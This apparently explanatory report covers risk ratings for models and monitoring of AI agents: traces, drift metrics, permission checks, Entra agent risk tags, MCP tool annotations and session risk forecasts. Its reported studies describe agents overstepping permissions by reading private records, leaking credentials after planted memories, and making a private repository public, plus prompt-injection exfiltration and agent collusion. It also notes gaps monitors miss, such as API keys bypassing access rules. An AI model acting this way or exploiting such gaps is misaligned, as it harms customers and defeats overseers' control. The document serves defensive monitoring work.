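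The agencies list exposure and purpose as factors, which overlap with scale and the decision affected, but they don't list reversibility. They also define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, so a bank that wants its ratings to reflect harm to customers has to add that itself.

Under the guidance, more material models should get stricter oversight. A bank may only need to identify immaterial models, monitor their performance, and watch for conditions that would make them material. It should also consider models together, since several may depend on the same data. If the shop's models for refunds and for approving new accounts read from the same customer table, one failed join could damage both.

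The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new guidance sets no fixed interval, according to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). How often a bank monitors a model now depends on the type of model, the availability of new data and the model's materiality. A low rating can therefore save a bank more work than before, which makes it more important to get the rating right.

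The guidance is not binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, and that it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. If a bank ran both of the shop's systems, the guidance would cover the refund model but not the refund agent, although the agent can send money itself. The agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to cover such systems. In April they said they would soon request information on how banks use AI, including agents. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note from July, still described that request as planned. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination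 program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has published a separate request, about its technology examinations, that mentions agentic AI.

In October 2026, unnamed sources told Reuters that the three supervisory agencies were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, how they monitor and approve the agents' actions, and how they can shut the agents down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

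### The EU's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act writes a kind of impact rating into law. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The law bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as those for social scoring. The high-risk level includes software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people's credit.

As of December 2026, the main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and there are now two starting dates:

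- December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement.
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on another delay if technical standards are late.

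A high-risk system already in use before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to postpone a redesign, even one that would make an old system safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The Act also requires providers, roughly the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to monitor high-risk systems after release. Under Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, they must have a documented monitoring system in proportion to the risk. They must actively collect and analyze performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. A dashboard of input drift would hardly be enough, since it doesn't show whether the system's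 answers are right.

The amendment postponed the high-risk classification and requirements but not Article 72. The monitoring duty will have little practical effect before December 2027 because there are no requirements to check against until then. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. The original Act provided for a binding template, but providers no longer have to follow one, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

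Legal 500's list of high-risk uses doesn't include scoring refund requests for fraud, so the refund model is probably not high-risk under the Act. The legal class doesn't replace the company's own rating, because a pricing model could ruin a shop without being high-risk in law.

### How ratings go wrong

The simplest failure is a rating that stays at "unknown". That rating is meant for models nobody has assessed, but a busy team can easily leave it in place for years. If alert rules cover only low, medium and high, an alarm on an unrated model may reach nobody. A company can avoid this by treating "unknown" as high until someone enters a rating, which also gives the model's owner a reason to rate it.

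A rating can also become outdated when the company uses a model for a new purpose. Suppose the shop starts offering payment in installments and uses the refund model's score to decide who qualifies. The model and its inputs are the same, so no drift metric will change if the same customers apply. But a mistake can now deny someone credit, so the rating should be high. The new use would probably count as credit scoring under the AI Act.

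The bank guidance recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. AWS recommends that model cards list a model's unintended uses, but someone still has to read the card before connecting the score to a new system. The shop could enforce those limits by requiring each new system to request access to the score and state how it will use it. Growth can also make a rating outdated, even if the use stays the same. At ten times the volume, the refund model could cost the shop $22,500 a week.

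Some systems never get a rating because nobody knows they contain a model. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, an article about state bank examinations, gives the example of a vendor that adds AI to existing software in a routine update. A yearly review of ratings won't find such a system unless staff also review recent changes to purchased software.

The hardest failure to prevent is a team lowering a model's rating to avoid review. If a high rating means a month of extra testing, a team with a deadline has a reason to choose medium. A team can also split one large model into several smaller ones, each below the limit for closer review. The bank guidance warns about conflicts of interest between model developers and validators, and calls for challenge by independent experts with enough standing in the organization to get changes made.

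The AI Act has a similar weak point, because a provider may conclude that its own system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, even though it falls under a use listed in Annex III. The provider must document that assessment before release and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendment kept these duties but reduced the information the provider has to register.

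Inside a company, someone outside the development team should approve any reduction in a model's risk rating. SageMaker's model card versions preserve the old rating and the stated reasons, so an auditor can look for reductions made shortly before a release. Checking a few randomly chosen medium-rated models each year also helps, because an auditor who reviews only changes will miss models that were rated too low from the start.

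## Recording an agent's actions and measuring how they change

The refund agent can pay out money without approval, so the shop needs a record of its actions to know what it did last week and whether that differs from what it usually does.

### What a trace must hold

For each session, the trace should record the user's request, the model, the agent's version, the version of the prompt (the developers' standing instructions to the model), the account whose permissions the agent used, and the customer it was acting for. If the agent starts paying larger refunds the day after someone edits the prompt, staff can connect the two only if the trace includes the prompt version.

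For each action, the trace should record the tool, its arguments, the result the tool returned to the agent, and the actual effect. The result and the effect can differ, as in this invented session. A customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken, and version 14 of the agent, with version 9 of the prompt, handles the complaint through the shop's refund account.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result returned to the agent | Actual effect |
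|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lookup | Order 5521 | Lamp, $40, delivered three days ago | None |
| 2 | Refund | Order 5521, $40 | Error: timeout | Provider pays $40 |
| 3 | Refund | Order 5521, $40 | Success | Provider pays $40 |
| 4 | Email | Customer's address, "We have refunded $40" | Sent | Customer receives the email |

The payment provider made the first payment but answered too late, so the agent tried again, and the customer received $80 for a $40 lamp. The results in the fourth column and the agent's own email both suggest a single payment. The shop has to fill in the last column from the provider's records, for example by matching every payment with a trace once a day. The matching also uncovers payments that have no trace, which means some actions are bypassing the log.

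### What OpenTelemetry leaves optional

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for the records software keeps of its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a list of named attributes. A session with an agent produces many spans, linked by a conversation ID.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the format for recording a tool call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the format for recording an agent run. They treat the parts of a trace as follows.

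| Part of the trace | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Tool name | Recommended |
| Arguments and result of a tool call | Opt-in |
| User's messages and the agent's instructions | Opt-in |
| List of tools the agent could have used | Opt-in |
| Agent version, conversation ID, requested model | Required when available |
| Type of error | Required if the call failed |
| Who authorized the agent, and within what limits | No attribute |
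| Actual effect | No attribute |

With the default settings, the record of the lamp session would therefore contain a lookup, a refund that timed out, a second refund and an email, but no order number or amount. It might also miss some calls, because application code often runs tools directly and automatic recording may not capture those calls. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add their own recording where the automatic recording has gaps.

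The missing information that matters most to auditors is about authorization. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions identify the software that ran, but not who authorized it to act, under what constraints, or whether those constraints held. A company can add its own attributes to record this.

The conventions have separate attributes for the model that the agent requested and the model that answered. A request for "gpt-4" may be answered by a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". If the provider moves the general name to a newer version, the agent's behavior may change even though no one at the shop changed the agent, and the cause will be visible only in the second attribute.

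The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI part in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that this part now has its own repository. In October, Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, described the generative AI part as not yet stable and warned that a dashboard that filters on a renamed attribute may silently lose part of its data. A drift monitor can register this loss as a change in behavior. For example, if the servers that handle most refunds switch to the new names first, refunds will appear to have become rare in a monitor that still filters on the old names.

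### The privacy cost of storing arguments

The arguments in an agent's tool calls contain names, addresses, order histories and the text of emails. Recording them copies personal data from systems with restricted access into a monitoring system that many engineers can open. OpenTelemetry gives storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules as reasons not to record messages and instructions by default. A company that wants to record them can put them directly on the spans, which suits test environments, or keep them in a separate store and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic.

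To measure drift, the shop can often store facts computed from the arguments rather than the arguments themselves. Examples are the refund as a share of the price paid, whether an email went to the address on the order, and whether the agent looked up an order before refunding it. These facts contain much less personal data than the arguments. Investigators still need the full arguments of individual sessions, but the shop could delete those after 90 days, since nearly all its frauds are discovered within 60. It could keep the computed facts for two years as a baseline.

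Some companies send all tool calls through a gateway, so that recording doesn't depend on each agent's code. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes one, now in public preview, that logs each tool call with the identity behind it and a status such as "completed", "error" or "denied by policy". Only people in approved roles can read the full contents of requests. However, a gateway records only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with its own password for a payment system could call that system directly without being logged.

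### Changes in the mix of tools

The simplest measure of action drift is the share of calls that go to each tool, because it can be computed from tool names alone. Suppose the refund agent makes 10,000 calls a week in 2,000 sessions, and those shares change as follows.

| Tool | Baseline | Current | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 70% | 55% | 0.036 |
| Refund | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
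| Email | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.12 |

By the customary cut-offs for PSI, 0.12 warrants an investigation.

The shop cannot tell from the shares alone which count has changed. If the agent still makes 10,000 calls a week, refunds have risen from 2,000 to 3,500, and the agent may be refunding too much. But the shares would be the same if refunds had stayed at 2,000 and lookups had fallen from 7,000 to about 3,100, in which case the agent may have stopped checking orders properly. The shop should therefore track the number of calls per session as well as the shares.

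Some products that advertise drift detection for agents don't measure the agent's actions. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026), for example, compares a user's prompts with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. The resulting score can serve as a warning about a request, but it doesn't depend on which tools the agent then calls.

### Changes in the order of calls

The population stability index (PSI) of tool shares can't detect a change in the order of calls. Suppose every session consists of one lookup, one refund and one email. In the baseline, 95% of sessions start with the lookup and 5% with the refund. Later, 60% start with the lookup and 40% with the refund, so the agent often issues a refund before checking the purchase. Each tool still accounts for a third of all calls, so the PSI is zero.

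The shop can detect this change with transition probabilities, the chances that one call follows another. It counts how often each tool comes first in a session and how often it comes directly after each of the other tools, then applies a drift metric to those shares. The PSI for the first call of the session is 0.89.

With three tools and markers for the start and end of a session, there are 15 possible transitions. With 30 tools there are about 960, most of them rare, so the problems with small samples and empty bins return. Grouping similar tools helps, as does tracking only the transitions that matter, such as those that lead to a payment. Transitions also cover only neighboring steps. If the agent looks up one order and then refunds another, the transition from lookup to refund looks normal.

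Edit distance compares whole sessions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements of steps needed to turn one sequence into another. For example, the distance between the usual "lookup, refund, email" and the reordered "refund, lookup, email" is 2. To monitor drift, the shop can compute each new session's distance to the most similar baseline session, divide it by the length of the longer of the two sessions, and check whether the results are growing over time.

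Edit distance counts all steps equally. A session with a second lookup and a session with a second refund are both one step away from the usual sequence, though the lookup is harmless and the refund may be a double payment. Giving payments more weight corrects this, but somebody has to choose the weights.

### Changes in the arguments

An agent can call the usual tools in the usual order and still act differently because the arguments have changed. Monitoring the arguments resembles monitoring an ordinary model's inputs, with one metric for each argument, such as Wasserstein distance for refund amounts and Jensen-Shannon divergence for reason codes. Some arguments, such as order numbers, make no sense as categories. Almost every order number is new, so a drift metric on them would be near its maximum every week.

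Relations between arguments are usually more informative than single values. If the agent starts adding $5 to every refund as an apology, a $40 refund becomes $45 and stays in the same $25 to $100 bin. But the refund as a share of the price paid rises from 100% to 112.5%, which stands out because it was almost always 100% before.

Tool-call arguments can drift even if nobody changes the model, the prompt or the tools. Many agents keep a memory of each user's preferences and read from it in later sessions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether irrelevant memories affect tool calls. In one example, the agent remembers that a user skims novels. When that user asks for a large merge of product catalogs, the agent sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

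One study ran eight models on 105 professional tasks with no memories, with neutral memories, and with biased memories that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift. It then measured the share of critical arguments that changed from the value chosen without memories to a worse one. The share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories, depending on the model, and 38% to 83% with biased memories.

These are worst cases, because the researchers refined each scenario over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible. When they gave the models memories written for a different scenario, which shared no words with the task, the effect fell to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 41% for GPT-5.4, but stayed well above the level for neutral memories.

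Real tools have arguments of the same kind. A scan of 6,062 tools in a public registry flagged 608 as susceptible. Dabas and colleagues then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case the model made a private code repository public, although it contained software subject to health privacy law.

This kind of drift would be hard to detect in averages. Suppose the refund tool has a setting for a quick or a full check of the return, and the agent normally chooses the quick one 5% of the time, but 55% of the time for the 2% of customers about whom the agent's memories mention impatience. The overall share of quick checks rises from 5% to 6%, for a PSI of 0.002. Comparing customers with and without such memories would reveal the drift, but only if the trace includes the memories that the agent retrieved.

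### Combining the measures in an index

Separate metrics for tools, order and arguments soon crowd a dashboard, so a single number is tempting. *Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) proposed one called the Agent Stability Index. It combines 12 measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Group of measures | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests |
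| Tool usage | 0.25 | Chi-squared for tool frequencies, edit distance for sequences, a divergence for arguments |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | How often agents agree |
| Behavioral boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, types of error, human interventions |

Software computes the index over a window of the latest 50 interactions and reports drift if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. The baseline is the first 20 interactions of each workflow.

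Rath simulated 847 workflows, including the behavior of the language models in them. In these simulations, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often real agents drift or how much damage drift does.

The weights also make the index insensitive to actions. If an agent's choice of tools, their order and their arguments all changed completely while everything else stayed perfect, the index would fall to exactly 0.75. The alarm would not go off, because it requires a value below 0.75. A quarter of the index also does not apply to a single agent such as the shop's.

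The short baseline is also a problem. If each interaction were one call to one of three tools, PSI between a baseline of 20 interactions and a window of 50 would average about 0.14 even without drift, which is more than the 0.12 in the example with 10,000 calls. A team that wants a summary number would do better to divide each metric by its own threshold and show the highest result, because an average can hide one bad metric.

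### Why an agent's baseline is harder to choose

The right mix of tools depends on the task. Suppose half the refund agent's calls come from questions about deliveries, which need no refunds, and half from complaints, until a faulty batch of lamps raises the share from complaints to seven eighths.

| | Lookup | Refund | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Complaints | 50% | 40% | 10% |
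| Total when complaints are half of calls | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Total when complaints are seven eighths of calls | 55% | 35% | 10% |

This is the shift that gave a PSI of 0.12, yet the agent handles each kind of request as it did before. PSI can also miss a change in the agent's behaviour. If complaints fell to 40% of calls while the agent's mix for complaints moved to 40/50/10%, the total would stay at 70/20/10% and the PSI would be zero, although refunds had risen from 40% to 50% of the calls in complaints.

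Drift measurements should compare an agent's behavior on similar tasks. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the bank Barclays, do this in *MI9*, a framework for controlling agents. It keeps a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals, recording the frequencies of events, tools and sequences. It uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare current behavior with the baseline, and a rank-based test for quantities such as response time. If a trading agent's positions change while its goal remains "portfolio optimization", that counts as drift. If the goal has changed, the agent may get a new baseline.

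If agents report their own goals, one that has gone wrong could get a fresh baseline by announcing a new goal. *MI9* therefore requires the declared goal to fit the agent's behavior and outside context before it accepts a new baseline. The shop could more simply sort sessions by the customer's first message, which arrives before the agent has done anything.

*MI9* treats drift as a risk factor, not a violation. Drift can lead to closer monitoring, a review of permissions or a human check, depending on how much autonomy the agent has. That seems appropriate, since drift can have many harmless causes. The whole framework detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 synthetic scenarios, but a language model wrote the scenarios and their logs. The figure also covers all six components together, so it doesn't show how well drift detection works on its own.

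A further difficulty is that calls in the same session are not independent. If sessions have m calls each and the correlation between calls in a session is ρ, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 5 calls per session and a correlation of 0.3, the agent's 10,000 calls provide about as much information as 4,500 independent ones. With 50 calls per session, they provide about as much as 640. In a small deployment, this reduction can determine whether a change is statistically significant. If the baseline and the current week each contained ten sessions of 50 calls, each would have an effective sample of about 32, and PSI would have to exceed about 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level. Shuffling whole sessions between the baseline and the current period is a safer way to get a p-value, since it doesn't require an estimate of the correlation.

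A new tool has no baseline. If the shop gives the agent a tool for issuing store credit and it soon accounts for 15% of calls, it can add 1.8 to the PSI by itself, because its bin was empty in the baseline. The alarm is correct but useless, since everybody already knows about the new tool. *MI9* suggests borrowing a baseline from a similar goal or using conservative thresholds until enough data have come in. For a tool that pays out money, the shop should also have a person check the first hundred or so uses. Even a single call to a tool that nobody meant to give the agent justifies an alarm.

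### Replaying fixed tasks

A new model or prompt may change everything the agent does, so the old baseline no longer applies. If the shop just starts a new baseline, it will never examine the change that came with the update. It can avoid this by running the old and new versions of the agent on the same test tasks, in an environment with copies of real orders and a payment tool that moves no money.

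The same version can also act differently from one run to the next. Suppose the shop has 50 test complaints, and the old version pays before looking up the order in 2% of runs while the new version does so in 6%. With one run per complaint, the shop would expect 1 case from the old version and 3 from the new, a difference that could easily be chance. With ten runs per complaint, it would expect 10 and 30, which is much stronger evidence, though the shop should check that the extra cases don't all come from one or two complaints. Running the old version twice on the same complaints and comparing the results shows how much difference to expect from chance alone.

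It makes sense to repeat the test every week as well as after updates, in case the provider has changed the model. The shop occasionally needs to add tasks from recent traffic, because a set from last year won't include this year's complaints. But it should also keep the old tasks, so that it can compare results on the same tasks over time.

Replays can also help find the cause of a change. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to identify which memory misled an agent, including memories that an attacker planted. It restores the agent to its state just before an action and runs it twice from that point, once with its memories unchanged and once with one retrieved memory rewritten to remove any suspect instruction. If the next action differs between the runs in tool, arguments or execution (such as the order of calls), that memory probably caused the difference. Because runs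 vary by chance, the method repeats each pair and takes a majority vote.

In the paper's example, a flight-booking agent retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless. Another looks like routine payment information but contains an attacker's address, and the agent sends the user's credentials there. A filter that scored the text of the memories would flag the suspicious but harmless one. Only the replay that leaves out the memory with the attacker's address prevents the leak.

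A session with ten actions and five memories at each action needs 50 extra replays per round, and each replay runs to the end of the task. Because this takes so much computation, Pan and colleagues do it only in advance, to produce training data for a smaller model that estimates each memory's risk before the agent acts. The shop could use the replays themselves after an incident, when a delay of a few hours does no harm.

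### Comparing actions with permissions

A baseline records an agent's past actions, which may include actions it was not allowed to take. If the refund agent has opened other customers' records in half its sessions since its first day, every drift metric is zero.

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead measure whether an agent's actions exceed its permissions. For each task, they define the data the agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and the time in which it may act. A tool call counts as a violation if its name and arguments match an entry on the task's list of forbidden calls. This measure needs only a single session and no baseline so, despite the name, it doesn't measure drift in the sense of a change between two periods.

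The study covers 25,207 recorded runs of 13 models on 648 tasks in seven fields. Each task has a permitted solution that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that breaks the rules, with no attacker involved. In one example, a user asks the agent to write a follow-up email. The contact details in the request are sufficient, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

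The models that completed the most tasks also broke the rules most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models each completed at least 90% of tasks and broke the rules in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama models broke them in fewer than 18% of runs, but they completed only 27% to 63% of tasks, and an agent that does less has fewer chances to break a rule. Most violations involved reading too much data early in a run.

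These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because every task contains a deliberate temptation. The permitted solution also may not be feasible in every task, since people who checked 20 at random judged it feasible in only 70% of them. But at least one model completed 86% of the tasks the researchers analyzed without any violation, so most violations were avoidable.

The shop can't list the forbidden calls for every complaint in advance, but it can write general rules for the same four parts of the boundary.

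| Part of the boundary | Rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Data | Read only the orders of the customer who wrote |
| Tools | Use only lookup, refund and email |
| Scope | Refund only the items in the complaint, up to the price paid |
| Time | Do nothing more once the complaint is closed |

Software can check all four rules against the traces, but tool names alone are enough only for the rule about tools. Checking the rule about data requires the arguments and the customer's identity, because the agent uses the same tool to look up the right customer's order and a stranger's. Checking the rule about scope requires the action's actual effect, without which the software would miss the double payment for the lamp.

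Rules like these work from the agent's first session and also apply to new tools, but they cover only the kinds of overreach that somebody thought of. Drift metrics can reveal a change that nobody foresaw if it happens often enough to shift a distribution. The number of rule violations per 1,000 sessions is also worth monitoring for drift. If it rises from 3 to 9 after a model update, the shop should find out why before the agent handles more money.

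## Tagging the risk of agents and of single actions

If the shop checks its rules against traces once a day, it will find a forbidden refund only after the agent has paid it. To prevent the payment, software has to decide before the tool runs whether to allow the call, allow it and log it for review, ask a person, or block it. It can base this decision on risk tags for the agent, the tool, the single action, or the session so far.

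| Tag on | Example | When it appears | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Detected risk level "high" | After unusual sign-ins | Block the agent's access to company systems |
| Tool | "Read-only" | When a developer publishes the tool | Allow calls without asking |
| Action | "High", for a $900 refund | When the agent proposes the call | Ask a person about this call |
| Session so far | "Has read personal data" | After each call | Block or check calls that would otherwise pass |

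As with whole models, some of these tags are impact ratings and others are detected risk levels. An agent can have one of each.

### Agent tags in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra ID controls which people and programs can access a company's resources. Microsoft lists six detections that can lead Entra ID Protection, a part of Entra ID, to flag an agent.

| Detection | Trigger | Uses the agent's baseline |
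|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to reach resources it doesn't usually use | Yes |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Yes |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to open something it has no permission for | No |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in for a person whose account already looks suspicious | No |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator reports that someone has taken over the agent | No |
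| Threat intelligence | The activity matches a known pattern of attack | No |

Only two of the six compare the agent with its own past, and one records a person's verdict. All six concern sign-ins, access to resources or known attacks, so they show little about what the agent does inside a resource it is allowed to use. If the refund agent began refunding $400 for $40 lamps through its usual payment system and at its usual pace, probably none would go off.

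The detected risk level is low, medium or high. For agents, according to Microsoft, it reflects how likely it is that someone has compromised the agent, not how much damage the agent could do. Companies can add something much like an impact rating themselves by giving agents custom attributes, such as a data sensitivity of "Confidential". Access rules can select agents by attribute, so a company could block agents marked "Confidential" at medium risk and the others only at high risk.

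These access rules, which Microsoft calls Conditional Access, apply when an agent requests an access token, a temporary pass to one resource. For an agent that uses its own identity, a rule can only block access, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*. The agent can't prove its identity with a second login step, as a person who looks suspicious can.

A risk level affects an agent's access only if a rule acts on it. Microsoft warns that without such a rule, its platform may record an agent as high risk and still issue it tokens. A Microsoft-managed policy blocks high-risk agents automatically, and Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* advises companies to check that this policy is on. The guide also recommends running any new rule in report-only mode first, which logs what the rule would have blocked.

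These rules don't cover some agents because of how they sign in. An agent with its own user account, including a mailbox and a calendar, needs a separate rule. If an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in employee, the company has to apply the rule to the employee instead. If an agent uses an API key, a fixed password for software, Entra's rules don't apply. Many payment providers accept API keys, so a block in Entra might cut the shop's refund agent off from the company's files but still leave it able to pay out money.

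Administrators can close an alert with "confirm safe", which tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity in future, or "dismiss risk", which clears the alert but leaves the detection unchanged. If the refund agent had a good reason to open an unfamiliar customer database, "dismiss risk" is the safer choice, because the system should still flag the next such access, which may not be legitimate.

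### Microsoft's October 2026 additions

On October 19, 2026, Microsoft announced a broader tag called Dynamic Agent Risk. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026), it combines signals from identity, data, devices, networks and the agent's own activity, and updates the assessment as the agent works. Some of the signals indicate that the agent's actions are moving away from what the user or the company intended.

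This addresses a weakness in Entra's risk level, which mainly concerns attackers, although an agent can do harm without being attacked. Hayete Gallot of Microsoft Security says in The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* that agents may collude to reach their objectives "without needing to be compromised".

The new tag also reflects which resources an agent can reach and how much harm it could do, so it combines an impact rating with a detected risk level. This is convenient for automatic rules, but a rise could mean either that the agent has gained a new permission or that it has started to misbehave, and staff would need to see the two parts separately to tell which.

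A companion feature, Dynamic Conditional Access, can stop an agent from writing while still letting it read, limit the data it can reach, require a person's approval, or halt it altogether. In Help Net Security's example, an agent that processes expenses comes across suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated. The system removes its permission to approve expenses but still lets it review them. Help Net Security gives no release date or detection rates for these features.

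### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, which run on servers that anyone can write. A developer can attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains the annotations and the cautious defaults that software should use when they are missing.

| Annotation | Question | If missing | Example of use |
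|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Try again after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Check the result for untrusted content |

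If the refund tool in the lamp session had carried the annotation "not idempotent" and the agent's software had followed it, the second $40 refund would have waited until somebody checked the first. A better fix would be to change the tool so that the payment provider recognizes and ignores a repeated request.

The word "destructive" is less helpful for payments. A refund adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so a developer could honestly mark it non-destructive, even though the shop may never get the money back. Moving a file to the trash could count as destructive, yet anyone can restore it. An earlier version of the blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes a proposed reversibility annotation that would separate these cases.

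The main problem is that the server's developer writes the annotations, and nothing in the protocol guarantees that they are true. A malicious developer could mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. MCP therefore requires software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This removes most of the value of "read-only" on an unknown tool, because the annotation is useful mainly as a reason to skip a check. Software can sensibly ignore an unknown developer's reassurances but still act on the warnings, since believing a false warning leads only to an unnecessary question.

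Even among honest developers, many leave the annotations out, and client software doesn't always apply the cautious defaults. If the shop needs a guarantee, it has to enforce the limit outside the annotations. If the lookup tool connects to the order database through a read-only account, the agent can't use the tool to change an order, regardless of the annotation.

### Five calls by the refund agent

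Tool annotations are the same for every call, so a $15 refund and a $900 refund look equally risky. A tag on a single action can depend on the call's arguments, such as the refund amount. The table shows five calls tagged by simple rules that the shop's staff might write in advance.

| Call | Reason for the tag | Tag | Response to the call alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order for a lamp | Changes nothing and returns only the order | Low | Allow |
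| Refund $40 for the lamp | Hard to recover, but small and within the price paid | Low | Allow and log |
| Refund $900 for a sofa | Hard to recover and large | High | Ask a person |
| Read the customer's phone number, address and past orders | Changes nothing, but exposes personal data | Medium | Allow and log |
| Email a courier outside the company | Nobody can recall the email | Medium | Allow and log |

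The agent may have good reasons to read the customer's details, such as checking where the lamp went, and to email a courier about damaged parcels. But if it does both in one session, the email may contain the customer's address and purchase history. If the courier's email address came from a fraudster's message, the fraudster now has that data, even though each call passed its own check.

A session tag solves this by carrying information from earlier actions to later ones. Once the agent has read a customer's personal data, software can raise the tag from medium to high on any email to an outsider other than that customer, and ask a person whether to send it. An email the agent sent to the courier before reading the data can't contain that data.

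The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out the "lethal trifecta". Language models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's, so someone who controls the untrusted content may be able to make an agent with all three send out the private data. The refund agent meets all three conditions in almost every session, because its job is to read customers' messages, look up their orders and reply. A rule against the combination would shut the agent down, so the shop needs a narrower one, for example that emails go only to the address on the order unless a person approves another.

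One proposal for MCP, co-written by staff at GitHub and OpenAI, would attach sensitivity labels to tools' results as well as to the tools. A session's sensitivity could then rise but never fall. This is safe but makes long sessions awkward, because once the agent reads one sensitive record, the rest of the session is treated as sensitive. The shop can limit this by starting a new session for each complaint, provided the agent doesn't keep the old data in its memory.

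Session tags can also track total amounts. If refunds above $100 need approval, the agent could pay $900 in nine refunds of $100 without approval. The shop should apply the limit to the agent's total refunds for the session, and probably to the customer's total for the month as well.

### SafetyDrift's forecast for a session

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, use a session tag to forecast trouble. Their "safety drift" is a series of actions in one session that each look safe but together break a rule, so it is not a change between two periods. The tag has three parts:

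- **Data exposure** is the most sensitive data the agent has read so far: none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials (such as passwords).
- **Tool escalation** is the most powerful ability it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network.
- **Reversibility** says whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

Data exposure and tool escalation can only rise during a session. The three parts have 60 possible combinations, and twelve rules sort them into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. In the courier example, looking up the order leaves the session at "safe". Reading personal data moves it to "mild", and the email then moves it straight to "violated", because the email is an irreversible network action that follows access to sensitive data. Without that access, the same email would move the session only to "mild".

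The forecast uses a Markov chain, a model in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current level. Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often sessions moved from each level to each other level, and put the resulting probabilities in a table, P. The chance of a violation within h steps from level i is then

[Pʰ] at row i, column "violated"

For example, a session at "critical" stayed there in 93% of steps and moved to "violated" in 7%. The chance of a violation within five steps is therefore 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. The monitor intervenes when this chance exceeds a threshold.

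The data came from the model Claude Sonnet carrying out 40 invented office tasks in a simulated environment, usually about nine times each. Violations depended heavily on the type of task.

| Type of task | Traces | Traces with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
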